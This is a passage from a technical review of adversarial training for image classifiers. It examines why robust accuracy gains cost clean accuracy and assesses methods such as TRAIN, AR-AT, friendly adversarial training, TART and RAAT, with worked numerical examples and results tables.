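| MNIST | 16 of 784 | 8% / 2% | 3.6 / 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 of 3,072 | 4% / 4% | 6.2 / 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 3,584 of 150,528 | 2% / 2% | 5.7 / 6.5 |

The on-manifold shares for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are what chance would give, and the share for MNIST is higher than chance, although Shamir and colleagues take these small shares as support for their dimpled manifold model. CIFAR-10 is the only dataset where an on-manifold attack has to be larger than expected by chance. The networks are clearly vulnerable to off-manifold changes, but these figures give little support to the model's claim that training makes networks especially sensitive in those directions.

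Cianfarani and colleagues found low similarity between the representations of standard and robust networks, which is also some evidence against the claim that adversarial training only deepens the dimples. It is not decisive, because two networks can have similar boundaries despite different representations.

Shamir and colleagues say they cannot yet explain why adversarial examples for one network often fool another. They hope that the shape of the manifold, which all networks share, explains this. This explanation is unlikely to cover every case, because Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that come from quirks of the classifier rather than from the data.

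### Nobody knows the manifold of photographs

The main weakness of this research is that the manifold has to be estimated for photographs, so whether a perturbation counts as "off-manifold" depends on the model that estimates it. Shamir and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 manifold 128 dimensions, while Pope and colleagues' highest estimate was 26. The part of a random perturbation that is tangent to the manifold is typically 9% of the perturbation's length with 26 dimensions and 20% with 128.

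The autoencoders were also imprecise. Shamir and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 autoencoder on only two classes, planes and cars. They report an average ℓ2 distance of 7.88 between its reconstructions and the original images, although the average squared error they also report implies a distance of about 0.55. Both distances are larger than the roughly 0.30 that an attack needed to move an image. Shamir and colleagues calculated the tangent directions at the reconstruction, so these may not be the right directions at the image itself.

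Stutz and colleagues found that on-manifold training helped less when the estimate of the manifold was poor. It raised clean accuracy a lot for the letters, less for handwritten characters and less still for pictures of clothing. On photographs of faces, most of the on-manifold examples looked unrealistic and the gain diminished.

Even a much better generator would leave some cases unclear. Kindermans and Staats note that lenses and image compression add small distortions to real photographs, so it is hard to say which changes leave the manifold. The same uncertainty affects methods that adjust adversarial training to the manifold's tangent directions, such as TART. If on-manifold training doesn't help on photographs, the conjecture may be wrong, or the generator may have produced the wrong images.

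## Why does clean accuracy fall when robust accuracy rises?

The most robust networks label clean images better than the first PGD-trained networks did, but they still trail standard networks. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 adversarially trained entries on RobustBench with standard classifiers, and none matched the best standard accuracy for its dataset. His data end in 2024 and leave out a stronger ImageNet network that Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained. These still appear to be the highest published figures:

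| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Best standard network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 with MeanSparse | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, Swin-L with MeanSparse | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |
| ImageNet, ViT-g/14 | 83.9% | 71.0% | 91.00% |

MeanSparse changes a network's features after training. A network modified this way has higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 than Bartoldson and colleagues' network (73.71%), which ranked first on RobustBench in April 2026, but almost the same clean accuracy.

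Comparing robust networks with the best standard networks can exaggerate how much accuracy is lost to adversarial training, because many of the standard networks are larger or were trained on more images. Bunzel tried to exclude networks that used extra data, but the filter seems unreliable. It fails to remove CoCa, a large model trained on images and text, which still has the best ImageNet score at 91.00%.

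A fairer test compares networks of the same architecture. Where Bunzel found an exact match, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. Some of the robust networks were trained on more images than their standard counterparts, so these averages understate the drop. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reports a similar gap on ImageNet, where three sizes of one transformer reached between 80.4% and 82.7% with standard training, about ten points more than with adversarial training.

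### How far can scale go?

The ViT-g/14 network has about a billion weights, five times as many as Swin-L. Its training data included DataComp-1B, a collection of about 1.3 billion captioned images from the web. To make PGD training affordable at this scale, the researchers used small images and weak attacks for most of the training, then finished with larger images and three-step attacks. Smaller networks in the same project show how accuracy changed with network size and data:

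| Network | Training data | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K (13 million images), same length of training | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K, 2.8 times as long | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M (400 million images) | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B | 83.3% | 68.2% |

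Clean and robust accuracy rise together in every row. The trade-off therefore applies to a given network and dataset, where changing a setting such as the TRADES weight β raises one and lowers the other. A better-resourced network can still improve on both.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimated where this improvement would stop on CIFAR-10. They trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million generated images of varying quality, and fitted formulas to the resulting losses. For generated images as good as real ones, the main formula is

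L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and β is a fitted exponent, not the TRADES weight. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, leaving a loss of E. The fitted limit on robust accuracy is about 90%. Getting close to it would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors available in 2024.

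This is a long extrapolation, since the record network needed only about 10²¹ operations. A better architecture or training method could also change the curve. The extrapolation concerns robust accuracy, and neither scaling study trained a standard counterpart for each network, so neither shows whether the loss of clean accuracy shrinks with scale.

### Is the conflict in the data?

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) argues that the data alone can force a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. In its model, each "image" has a label y of +1 or −1, one reliable feature and many weak ones. The reliable feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each weak feature follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

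Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η = 0.02. A single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all of them has a standard deviation of 1/√10,000 = 0.01. For an image with label +1, this average has a mean of 0.02, which is two standard deviations above zero, so its sign is right 97.7% of the time.

An attacker with ε = 0.04 can lower every weak feature by 0.04. Their average then has a mean of −0.02 and has the right sign only 2.3% of the time. The reliable feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.04 can't reverse its sign. The third row below shows the combination of both kinds of feature that gives the highest possible clean accuracy.

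| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (ε = 0.04) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Reliable feature only | 95% | 95% |
| Best combination for clean images | 99.2% | about 10% |

Tsipras and colleagues prove that the trade-off applies to every classifier on their data distribution. When the reliable feature is right 95% of the time, a classifier with clean error δ has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. More training data would not remove the trade-off, because the proof also covers classifiers built with exact knowledge of the distribution.

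Their experiments with linear classifiers on MNIST are consistent with this explanation. A standard classifier gave weight even to pixels weakly related to the label, while a robust one ignored them. Standard training on only the strongly related pixels also produced a robust classifier, and adding weaker pixels raised clean accuracy but reduced robustness.

Stutz and colleagues object that the attack in this model does not produce proper adversarial examples by their definition. The attack changes the most probable label along with the prediction, as in the striped-interval example. With the numbers above, the 10,000 weak features point to the wrong class so strongly after the attack that the original label typically has a probability below 1%, even though the reliable feature still supports it.

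The objection is weaker for photographs if the true label is what a person sees. A faint pattern across thousands of pixels could be good statistical evidence for "cat" without affecting how the picture looks. A standard network would gain accuracy from the pattern, while a robust one would have to ignore it. It is unknown how much of the accuracy on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet depends on such patterns.

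### Are there too few training images?

Even if the data contain enough reliable information, a training set may be too small for a network to learn it. Schmidt and colleagues studied this possibility in 2018 with a model that Wang and colleagues reuse in *Robust Alignment*. The model has two classes, each a cloud of normally distributed points, and the centre of one is the negative of the other's.

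Suppose each data point has 10,000 features. Each feature has a standard deviation of 5 and a mean of +1 for one class and −1 for the other, but which class has the positive mean varies by feature. A classifier with the right sign for each feature can add up the signed features and almost never make a mistake. An attacker who shifts every feature by 0.5 can halve the mean of this sum, but that still leaves it ten standard deviations from zero.

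A learner has to estimate the signs. One way is to multiply each training image by its label, average the results and use the averages as weights. This gives approximately:

| Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (ε = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | 0% |
| 4 | over 99.9% | 30% |
| 9 | over 99.9% | 99% |
| 25 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Random errors in the weights mostly cancel out on a clean image, but an attacker can exploit all of them. Robustness therefore takes several times as many training images as clean accuracy, for which a single image is enough.

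In this example clean accuracy never falls, so a shortage of images explains low robustness more directly than it explains lost clean accuracy. The shortage may also lower clean accuracy because robust training uses up information that would otherwise improve clean predictions. This fits Stutz and colleagues' finding that adversarial training needs more images to reach the same clean accuracy.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* gives a sense of how much more a robust network has to learn than a standard one. The researchers started from random noise and changed the pixels until a standard CIFAR-10 network gave one class a probability above 90%. The resulting inputs varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while natural images of a single class varied in about 10. How the network classifies these unnatural inputs doesn't affect its clean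 accuracy, but it does affect its robustness where they lie close to real images.

Extra data has also helped in practice, in the ImageNet results above and in Rice and colleagues' work on robust overfitting. In the ImageNet project, training on 13 million images instead of the original 1.3 million, without training for longer, raised clean accuracy by 1.0 point and robust accuracy by 1.4 points.

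A shortage of data can't fully explain the drop in clean accuracy, because more data doesn't always shrink the gap with standard training. Tsipras and colleagues varied the size of the MNIST training set and found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few images, but standard training overtook it as they added more. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020) also studies how extra data widens the gap between robust and standard models. Adversarial training can act as a useful constraint when data is scarce, but this benefit fades as the training set grows.

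### Do the classes lie far enough apart?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that the trade-off comes from current training methods and is not inherent in real images. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of another class. If the smallest such distance is more than 2ε, ε-balls around images of different classes do not overlap.

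| Dataset | ε | 2ε | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (a subset of the classes) | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few duplicated or very noisy images. The conclusion for MNIST also holds at the larger limit of 0.3 that Mądry and colleagues used.

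Yang and colleagues prove that whenever classes are at least 2r apart, there is a perfectly accurate classifier that stays correct under every change smaller than r. The classifier measures an input's distance to the nearest possible image of each class and picks the class with the smallest distance. An unaltered cat image is at distance 0 from the cat class and at least 2r from the dog class. Moving it by less than r changes each distance by less than r, so the cat class remains closer.

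The classifier in the proof requires knowledge of every possible image of each class, but the measurements cover only the images in the datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this gap but still expect high accuracy and robustness on the test sets, because they consider it rare enough for images of different classes to lie close together.

Wide separation between the classes in a dataset does not guarantee that an accurate and robust classifier exists, as data from Tsipras and colleagues' model shows. Two images with 10,000 independent weak features almost always differ by more than 4 in at least one of them, so their ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest difference in any single feature, is also more than 4. Even among 60,000 such images, the smallest distance between the classes would almost certainly be more than 100 times ε = 0.04. The dataset would easily pass the separation test, although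 no classifier can be both very accurate and robust on new images from the same model.

A robust classifier can also exist but be impossible to learn. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves this for a family of artificial tasks. Each task has a perfectly robust classifier, and a simple learner reaches 100% clean accuracy on all of them, but any learner's robust accuracy averages less than 51% across the family. The label can always be predicted from one fragile feature, but predicting it from the robust features requires a rule that differs from task to task.

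For example, suppose 20 robust features are each +1 or −1, and every combination has its own arbitrary label. There are about a million combinations, so 10,000 training images cover at most 1% of them. A learner that avoids the fragile feature has to guess on the other 99%, so its robust accuracy is about 50.5%. Photographs are surely more regular than this example, since similar pictures tend to have the same label. But the theorem shows that the training method isn't necessarily at fault when a good classifier exists and training doesn't find it.

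Yang and colleagues also found that PGD training, TRADES and a method that adds unlabelled images produced the smoothest and most robust networks in their comparison, but that all three did much better on training images than on test images. When they added dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, to TRADES and the method with unlabelled images, this gap narrowed and both clean and robust accuracy improved. At least some of the loss in clean accuracy can therefore be avoided with the same training data.

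Other evidence, including the work on excessive margins and Wang and colleagues' experiment with images near the boundary, also indicates that ordinary adversarial training gives up more accuracy than necessary. Wang and colleagues blame this loss on a mismatch between pixel space and latent space. In their ideal network, moving an image a quarter of the way along an attack would also move its latent representation a quarter of the way at every layer.

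Meeting this ideal does not guarantee that the classes stay separate. A network that gave every image the same representation would meet it exactly, and so would any network that is linear along the path of the attack. The boundary experiment is stronger evidence that training causes part of the drop in clean accuracy than that this explanation of the drop is correct.

### Does the true label change within the ε-ball?

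A fixed ε is also a problem if some changes within the limit turn one object into another. Training then teaches the network to ignore a difference that should change its prediction, which is called excessive invariance. For example, if an attack makes a horse look like a deer and the label stays "horse", the network learns to classify a deer-like image as a horse and could then mislabel real deer.

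Bartoldson and colleagues checked whether the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images on which AutoAttack fooled their best network were still recognizable after the attack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked images. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. They found 727 invalid images, about 7% of the whole test set. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong label. The rest showed no clear object.

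Removing the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. If people were right wherever the network was right, their average accuracy on the same images would be 96.46%. Invalid images therefore explain only a small part of the difference in accuracy between networks and people.

The comparison somewhat favors people, because the attacks targeted the network and not human vision. The judges also made mistakes on the clean versions of these images, so the attacks did not cause all of their errors. The 7% figure is a rough estimate because there were only three judges, all from the team that built the network.

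It is harder to say how much excessive invariance affects clean accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues have preliminary evidence that training attacks also create invalid images, but they did not measure the effect of removing those images. The problem probably grows as a network becomes more robust, because attacks on standard networks look like noise, while attacks on robust ones often produce recognisable objects. If so, excessive invariance can't easily explain why clean accuracy falls even in modestly robust networks.

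The finding also shows that the separation measurements, which compare only dataset images, do not rule out plausible pictures of another class inside the ball around an image. Every CIFAR-10 test image is at least 0.220 from the nearest training image of another class, but people see a different object in some images that an attack changed by only 0.031.

### Do features interfere with one another?

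*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) attributes adversarial examples to the way networks store features. A layer with n units has n perpendicular directions, so it can represent at most n features without overlap. But if most features are absent from most images, the layer can represent many more by giving them directions that are only nearly perpendicular, which is called superposition.

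Features with overlapping directions can interfere with each other. Suppose 100 features each overlap slightly with the direction for "wheel", so that activating one of them at strength 1 adds 0.1 to the wheel signal, and the network ignores wheel signals below 0.3. An ordinary image that activates two of these features at strength 1 adds only 0.2, which is below the threshold. An attacker who activates all 100 at a strength of just 0.05 adds 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5, which is above the threshold, so the network falsely detects a wheel.

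Gorton and Lewis tested whether superposition makes networks more vulnerable to attack, using small networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. They increased superposition by making the features rarer in the training data. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip when the network arranged features in opposite pairs.

They then trained the same kind of network on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. This reduced the number of features the network represented. In the networks they compared in detail, average interference was about half as large after adversarial training. Some robust networks resisted attacks better than their amount of superposition would suggest, so the arrangement of the features also seems to matter.

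Superposition can't be measured directly in a real classifier because nobody knows all of the classifier's features. Gorton and Lewis instead trained sparse autoencoders, which are trained to reconstruct a layer's activations from a few active features at a time, on ImageNet ResNet-18 networks, one standard and three with increasingly strong ℓ2 adversarial training. The more robust the network, the more accurately the autoencoder reconstructed its activations, which suggests less superposition.

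In a second test, a PGD attack raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, while the single-step FGSM attack raised it only to 128. The increase under PGD fits the theory, but the FGSM result suggests that an attack doesn't always spread across many features in that stage.

If superposition causes adversarial vulnerability, a network of a given size has to store fewer features to become more robust, and some of the lost features would have helped it classify clean images. The experiments on small networks support the link between superposition and robustness well, but they measured reconstruction error, not classification accuracy. For ResNet-18, Gorton and Lewis could change robustness but not superposition, and they acknowledge that there may be other causes. If a network dropped fragile features for the reason Tsipras and colleagues give, its activations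 would also be easier for an autoencoder to reconstruct, so the ResNet-18 test can't separate the two explanations.

### Which explanations conflict?

The clearest conflict is between Tsipras and colleagues, who think the data may force a trade-off, and Yang and colleagues, who think real images do not. The other explanations can overlap, but they differ on what would remove the loss of clean accuracy:

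| Cause of the loss | Would unlimited training images remove it? | Would a much larger network remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Useful but fragile features in the data | No | No |
| Too few training images | Yes | No |
| Shortcomings of the training method | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
| True labels that change within the ε-ball | No | No |
| Interference between features | No | Yes |

People can correctly label about 96% of the valid attacked CIFAR-10 images, which suggests that the images contain enough reliable information for far more robustness than current networks have, and that the data are not the main obstacle at present. Reliable features may still not be enough to match the 99.5% clean accuracy of the best standard networks. As Tsipras and colleagues point out, some of those networks' advantage on benchmarks may come from patterns that people don't use. A few percentage points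 of the trade-off could therefore be inherent, even if most of it is not.

A shortage of images and interference between features can both contribute to the fall in clean accuracy, and the ImageNet results suggest that the effects of data and network size depend on each other. Moving from ViT-L to the larger ViT-H raised robust accuracy by only 0.2 points with ImageNet alone, but by 2.2 points with ImageNet-21K and longer training. Clean accuracy rose by 1.7 to 1.8 points in both cases.

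The explanations also differ in how they account for changes in the latent space. If robust networks drop fragile features, classes that differ mainly in those features should move closer together. This would produce the mixed neighbourhoods that Mi and colleagues found among clean test images. On this view, no training method could fully restore the neighbourhoods without losing some robustness.

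Su and colleagues found that the compact classes formed during long PGD training were much clearer among training images than among test images. This points more towards a failure to generalise, which may come from too little data or poor training. The evidence is not decisive, because a large network can also memorise images whose reliable features are ambiguous.

Excessive invariance would mainly mix classes that a small change can turn into one another, such as horses and deer. Interference could explain some of the benefits of adversarial training, since a network with fewer overlapping features should have clearer ones, like the recognisable features that Engstrom and colleagues found. If interference is the cause, wider networks should also lose less of their structure. Cianfarani and colleagues found that widening a network barely restored the differences between its layers. This is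 slight evidence against interference, although they did not measure superposition or the separation of classes.

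## Can training keep the latent structure and still give robustness?

Several training methods are designed to preserve the arrangement of images in the latent space. Their results help test whether adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by disturbing that arrangement. If it does, preserving the arrangement should raise clean accuracy without lowering robust accuracy. However, most of these methods also use a second network, weaker attacks or more clean images, any of which could raise clean accuracy, so a gain alone is not enough to confirm the explanation.

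### TRAIN: copying a standard network's neighbours

Mi and colleagues designed TRAIN to prevent the disorder they had measured in the penultimate layer. It trains two networks side by side: a small standard network that trains only on clean images, and a larger robust network that uses PGD training, TRADES or a similar method. The robust network has an added penalty for arranging the images differently from the standard network.

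For each batch, TRAIN computes the penalty as follows:

1. **Distances.** In each network, it measures the distance between every two images as one minus the cosine of the angle between their latent representations.
2. **Nearest neighbour.** For each image, it subtracts the distance to the nearest neighbour from all the distances, so that the nearest neighbour is always at 0.
3. **Probabilities.** It subtracts each result from 2 and divides by the total over all the other images. The outcome is treated as the probability that each of them is a neighbour.
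4. **Comparison.** It adds up p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) over all pairs, where p is the standard network's probability and q the robust network's.

Suppose a batch contains one cat and three other images:

| Other image | Standard network: distance, probability | Robust network: distance, probability |
|---|---|---|
| Another cat | 0.10, 46.5% | 0.20, 35.4% |
| Dog | 0.80, 30.2% | 0.25, 34.5% |
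| Truck | 1.10, 23.3% | 0.50, 30.1% |

The penalty for the first cat is about 0.04. The robust network can lower it by moving the dog and the truck farther from the first cat than the other cat is. Mi and colleagues chose probabilities because the two latent spaces differ so much that the distances are hard to match directly.

CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, so in a batch of 128, an image has on average only 1.3 others of its own class. On this dataset, the penalty therefore mostly preserves how similar the classes are to one another. The published formula uses attacked images to compute the robust network's distances, although the stated aim is to preserve relations among clean images. If the code follows the formula, the penalty also trains robustness directly.

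On CIFAR-100, adding TRAIN to TRADES made classes more compact in t-SNE plots and improved accuracy. In the comparison that accompanies the plots, clean accuracy rose from 56.50% to 65.28%, and accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 30.93% to 33.97%. In the main results table, where the TRADES baseline is quoted from another paper, accuracy rose from 58.61% to 67.47% on clean images, from 28.66% to 34.99% under PGD, and from 25.94% to 28.95% under AutoAttack. The gain in that table is 6.3 points under PGD but 3.0 under AutoAttack, and the PGD gain would have been 4.1 points against the TRADES baseline from the first comparison.

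TRAIN helps less in other settings. On CIFAR-10, it raised the clean accuracy of TRADES by 1.4 points and its AutoAttack accuracy by 1.3. On CIFAR-100, adding it to ECAS, a method that adapts the attack during training, raised clean accuracy by only 0.6 points and AutoAttack accuracy by 1.1. Extra computation can't explain the gains, because TRAIN lengthens each epoch by only about 3%.

### Is it the geometry or the teacher?

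The standard network acts as a teacher, and a teacher could help for reasons unrelated to neighbours. Mi and colleagues compared several ways of using one on CIFAR-100:

| Addition to PGD training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.44% | 24.81% |
| Match the teacher's distances directly | 64.00% | 24.92% |
| Match the teacher's representation of each image, and avoid those of other images | 62.22% | 24.53% |
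| TRAIN, but adversarial training also influences the teacher | 62.10% | 25.78% |
| TRAIN | 66.39% | 25.81% |

TRAIN did best, so the kind of information taken from the teacher matters. But most of the gain in clean accuracy, 4.3 of 6.0 points, came from excluding the teacher from adversarial training. This fits the idea that the robust network needs an undisturbed latent structure to copy, although an undisturbed teacher would probably be more useful in other ways too.

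An older method, LBGAT, matches the robust network's class scores on attacked images to a standard teacher's scores on clean ones, without copying the teacher's neighbour relations. In *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024) ran LBGAT five times on CIFAR-100 with the same architecture that Mi and colleagues used. It averaged 68.17% clean accuracy and 26.92% under AutoAttack, which is slightly more clean accuracy than TRAIN achieved with TRADES but two points less robust accuracy.

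The comparison is rough because Mi and colleagues list a version of LBGAT combined with TRADES at only 60.64% clean accuracy and 29.33% AutoAttack accuracy, presumably with different settings. Adding TRAIN to that version raised clean accuracy by 4.8 points and AutoAttack accuracy by 0.8. The neighbour penalty therefore seems to improve on what the teacher achieves alone, but a teacher can recover a similar amount of clean accuracy without it.

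TRAIN also recovers less than half of the accuracy that TRADES loses relative to standard training on CIFAR-100, where a standard network of the same architecture reaches 78.11%.

### Which representation should move?

Waseda and colleagues tested more directly whether attacked images shift the latent representations of clean ones. They trained a network on both clean and attacked images, and added an invariance penalty on the distance between the latent representations of each image's clean and attacked versions. They found two problems.

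The first problem is that the gradients of the penalty and the classification loss conflict. For more than 40% of the network's parameters, a change that lowers the penalty raises the classification loss. The penalty pulls the attacked image's representation toward the clean image's, which should help, but it also pulls the clean representation toward the attacked one. Waseda and colleagues removed the second pull by treating the clean representation as fixed when they computed the gradient.

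The second problem is with batch normalisation, which rescales activations using their average and spread in each batch. Clean and attacked images have different statistics, so shared normalisation layers use a mixture that suits neither. Waseda and colleagues used separate normalisation layers for clean and attacked images during training. At test time, the network uses the layers for attacked images on every input, so it doesn't need to detect whether an image has been attacked.

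They tested both changes on a ResNet-18:

| Which representation the penalty moves | Normalisation | CIFAR-10: clean / AutoAttack | CIFAR-100: clean / AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Shared | 82.93% / 46.50% | 60.23% / 19.66% |
| Attacked only | Shared | 82.47% / 45.21% | 61.55% / 20.15% |
| Both | Separate | 84.35% / 47.96% | 62.41% / 22.45% |
| Attacked only | Separate | 85.51% / 49.30% | 67.04% / 22.25% |

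Holding the clean representation fixed helped little with shared normalisation, and on CIFAR-10 it lowered both clean and robust accuracy even though it removed most of the conflict between gradients. With separate normalisation, it raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 4.6 points with almost no loss of robustness. This is good evidence that pulling clean representations toward attacked ones harms accuracy, because the comparison involves no teacher or weaker attack that could explain the gain.

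It also suggests another reason why teachers help. A separate standard network has its own normalisation layers, and if adversarial training cannot change the network, attacked images cannot shift its representations. TRAIN's gain from shielding its teacher is equally consistent with this explanation and the neighbour account.

The full method, AR-AT, also includes a small network that predicts the clean representation from the attacked one, and it applies the penalty at several late layers. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 trained this way reached 67.51% clean accuracy and 23.38% under AutoAttack, compared with 54.74% and 23.60% for TRADES. In a two-dimensional plot, the classes were clearer than with the original penalty.

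Some conflict between clean accuracy and robustness remains. When Waseda and colleagues switched a trained CIFAR-10 network to its normalisation layers for clean images, clean accuracy rose from 87.93% to 92.84%, but accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from 52.13% to 1.98%. The two versions share all their other weights, so the same filters can support either high clean accuracy or robustness, depending on how the network rescales their outputs.

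### Stopping the attack early

Another approach is to weaken the training attack so that it disturbs the latent space less. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) argues that a full PGD attack can push an image so far into another class's region that the network can hardly learn to separate it from that class's images. The paper's method, friendly adversarial training, stops the attack a chosen number of steps, τ, after the network first misclassifies the image, and τ can be zero. If the attack never succeeds, it runs for the full number of steps.

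For example, the two-pixel classifier from the section on PGD training gives the image a score of 0.40. Each attack step lowers the score by 0.18, and a negative score means an error. If ε is 0.3, a full attack continues to −0.50. The friendly attack with τ = 0 stops after three steps, at −0.14, so the network trains on an image just beyond the decision boundary.

Zhang and colleagues justify stopping early with an upper bound on the robust error. An image counts as one error however confidently the network misclassifies it, so the bound does not require the attack with the highest loss.

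To show the mixing in hidden layers, they also warmed up a small eight-layer network on clean images from two CIFAR-10 classes, then used PCA to plot the outputs of its seventh layer. The classes were separate for clean images, heavily mixed for images altered by 20-step PGD, and much less mixed for images from the friendly attack. They made similar plots for the sixth and eighth layers, and for a larger network trained on all ten classes.

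These plots support the claim that full attacks produce harder training images. However, a friendly attack stops near the boundary by design, so less mixing is almost guaranteed. The plots don't show that the trained network arranges clean images better.

With a WideResNet-32-10 on CIFAR-10, friendly training reached 89.34% clean accuracy and 46.13% under 20-step PGD, compared with 87.30% and 45.80% for PGD training. Doubling friendly training's ε to 16/255 gave 87.00% clean accuracy and 49.86% under PGD. Friendly training still works at such large limits, where ordinary PGD training fails. Zhang and colleagues conclude that robustness need not compromise clean accuracy, but 89.34% is about six points below Mądry and colleagues' wide network with standard training.

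Friendly training looks less favourable under AutoAttack. In figures that Mi and colleagues quote from another paper, it has 87.97% clean and 47.48% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 85.17% and 51.69% for PGD training, a gain of 2.8 points in clean accuracy and a loss of 4.2 points in robust accuracy. Zhang and colleagues' own experiments also show a trade-off. As τ grew, clean accuracy fell, while robust accuracy rose and then levelled off at a τ of about 2. Friendly training needs fewer attack steps than PGD training, so its gain does not come from extra computation.

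### Choosing perturbations by their direction

TART weakens the training attack only for images whose perturbations point mostly off the estimated data manifold. According to *TART*, training on perturbations with a large component perpendicular to the manifold moves the decision boundary too much and lowers clean accuracy.

The method first trains an autoencoder on the images. To estimate the tangent directions at an image, it varies each number in the autoencoder's compressed version of the image, decodes the results, and finds the main direction in which the pixels change. When training the classifier, it attacks every image with the full ε and projects each perturbation onto the tangent directions. It then uses the attacked images for the half of the batch with the longest projections and clean images for the other half.

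On the circle from the earlier discussion of manifolds, the tangent direction at (1, 0) is vertical. A perturbation of (0.03, 0.04) therefore has a tangent part of 0.04, and one of (0.04, 0.03) has a tangent part of 0.03. In a batch of only these two, TART would train on the first attacked point and replace the second with its clean original.

Even the perturbations that TART keeps are mostly off the estimated manifold. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, perturbations made angles of 57° to 81° with the tangent space, so even the most tangential one had a larger component normal to the manifold than tangent to it. TART avoids the perturbations with the largest angles, but it can't provide on-manifold training.

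With a WideResNet-32-10 on CIFAR-10, it raised the clean accuracy of PGD training from 81.76% to 83.73% and its AutoAttack accuracy from 35.89% to 36.58%. For TRADES, clean accuracy rose from 79.85% to 81.95% and AutoAttack accuracy from 37.80% to 38.26%. These robust accuracies are all low because the researchers computed the tangent directions in advance, which ruled out the usual random cropping and flipping of images. The gains might shrink or disappear with cropping and flipping, which also reduce overfitting.

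The CIFAR-10 experiment also lacks an important control, which would leave a randomly chosen half of the images clean. TART leaves half of each batch clean, and training on clean images could raise clean accuracy regardless of the direction of the perturbations they replace.

An experiment on artificial data comes closer to such a control. It used points from a hemisphere placed in spaces of 100 to 400 dimensions, where the tangent directions are known exactly. One network was trained on the most tangential attacks and a second on the least tangential ones, with equal numbers of clean points. With 100 dimensions, four classes and ε = 0.03, the first network reached 96.0% clean and 63.0% robust accuracy, and the second 91.7% and 55.9%. The first also had higher clean accuracy in every other setting. Attack direction therefore matters when the manifold is known, but without a random group for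 comparison, it is unclear whether the most tangential attacks help or the least tangential ones do harm.

The theoretical argument adds little. It proves that the error rates on clean and attacked images differ by at most four times the total variation distance between their distributions, which ranges from 0 to 1. Off-manifold images never coincide with clean ones, so their distance is 1 and the bound allows any difference in error rates.

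### RAAT: letting representations change with the image

The methods above mostly try to keep attacked and clean representations together or limit the attack. Wang and colleagues instead want the representation to change in proportion to the image, as long as the predicted label stays the same. They call this robust alignment. If h(x) is the output of a hidden layer and Δ the full perturbation, then for every layer and every μ from 0 to 1,

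h(x + μΔ) − h(x) = μ · [h(x + Δ) − h(x)]

RAAT does not impose this equation directly. It combines PGD training with two changes. First, images that the network misclassifies under an attack of ε/10 receive only that weak attack, following the experiment on images near the boundary. Second, RAAT adds an interpolation penalty, called DICAR:

1. It makes two randomly cropped or flipped versions of an image and attacks each one.
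2. It blends the two attacked versions pixel by pixel, in random proportions.
3. It blends the network's predictions for the two unattacked versions in the same proportions.
4. It penalises the difference between the prediction for the blended image and the blended predictions, using a symmetrical relative of the KL divergence.

For example, suppose the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on one clean version and 0.7 on the other. For an equal blend, the target is 0.8. If the network gives "cat" a probability of only 0.5 on the blend of the attacked versions, training pushes the 0.5 and the 0.8 closer together.

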